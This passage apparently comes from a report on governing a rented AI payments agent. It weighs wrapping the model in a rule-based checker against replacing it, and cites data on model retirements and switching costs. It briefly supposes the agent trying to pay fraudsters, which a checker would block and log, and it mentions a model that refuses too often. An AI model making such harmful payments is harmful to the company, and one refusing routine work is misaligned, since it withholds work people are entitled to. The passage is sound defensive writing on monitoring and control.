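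Kim's data also suggest that bad experiences put little pressure on developers to change provider. About 7% of projects changed provider, whether or not they reported that the retirement had broken something. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the moves were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. A retirement is a different kind of problem from an unsafe action, so this is only indirect evidence. If the same pattern holds for unsafe actions, a checker would remove a pressure that was already weak.

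A checker could strengthen the case for replacing the model, because it records what the model tried to do. The accounts department might learn, for example, that the agent tried to pay a fraudster 14 times in a month, when it might otherwise have heard only about thefts that succeeded. The company can make such a record harder to ignore by deciding in advance what will trigger a replacement, such as five attempted payments to fraudsters in a month. It can also approve the wrapped model for a limited period, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

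### Three options for the payments agent

Suppose the company rents its model, has no proof that the model is safe, and can route every payment through a checker. It could wrap the model and keep using it, replace the model now without a checker, or wrap the model now while preparing to replace it.

| | Wrap only | Replace only | Wrap and prepare to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Postponed until the supplier retires the model | Paid now and again at the next retirement | Partly paid in advance, and probably lower each time |
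| Harm covered | Payments that break a written rule | Any mistakes the new model happens to avoid, with no guarantee | The same as wrapping, and later also mistakes that a better model avoids |
| Work lost | False blocks and time spent reviewing them | Disruption during the change | False blocks, reviews and the upkeep of tests |
| What remains if the supplier withdraws the model | The rules and records, but no agent | Whatever tests the company kept from the last change | The rules, the records and a tested successor |

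Wrapping alone only delays the work of switching models, because the supplier will eventually force a change. With 60 days' notice, a company that needs two months to switch, as Tursio did the first time, has no time to spare. If preparation cuts the work to two weeks, the company has more than six weeks left to deal with problems. Switching the payments agent may take more or less time than switching Tursio's search product, but preparation would still help.

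The preparation is fairly simple. The company can store the model's name in a settings file, which most developers don't do. In Kim's data, 94% of the moves required changes to source code. The company can also write its rules in an open language and keep its list of tools separate. It needs a set of past invoices, including forged ones, with the correct outcome for each, and it should run a second model on them from time to time. Kim also proposes an automatic check that compares the models named in the code with the providers' retirement notices and raises an error before the shutdown date.

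All this takes work, and a second model must pass the same internal vetting as the first. At Verint, no single replacement met every need, so the team chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involved reading files. A company that starts looking only after the retirement notice may find no approved model that fits its needs.

Wrapping alone is the best choice if the company expects to need the agent only briefly, or if it holds a copy of the model's weights and can keep running it. In both cases the supplier can't force a change while the agent is in use. The company must also be able to describe the agent's effects precisely and tolerate the rate of false blocks. A machine controller with a small set of commands might meet these conditions for many years.

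Replacing the model without wrapping it makes sense if the harm lies mainly in what the model writes or how it judges, another model does clearly better in the company's own tests, and switching is easy. For example, switching the model behind an assistant that drafts replies for staff to edit may take only a few changed lines of code, and a checker could do little about a misleading sentence. Replacement is a poor way to guard against a large theft, because nobody has verified the new model either.

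For most rented agents that act through a few well-defined tools, such as the payments agent, the strongest option is to wrap the model while preparing to replace it. The checker limits the damage that the current model or its replacement can do, and the preparation lets the company switch when the price rises, the supplier announces the model's retirement or the model refuses too often. Wrapping reduces lock-in here only if the company can also move the checker. If the checker's rules work only on one vendor's gateway, the company has exchanged part of its dependence on a model supplier for dependence on a security supplier.

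Sometimes none of the three is good enough. If the model is dangerous, no tested replacement exists, and nobody can write rules that would catch the harm, the company should take away the tools that make the model dangerous. The payments agent could still read invoices and draft payments, while a clerk enters each payment at the bank. The company would lose much of the time the agent had saved, and the clerk would have to check each draft against the supplier's records, because a forged invoice can fool a person too.
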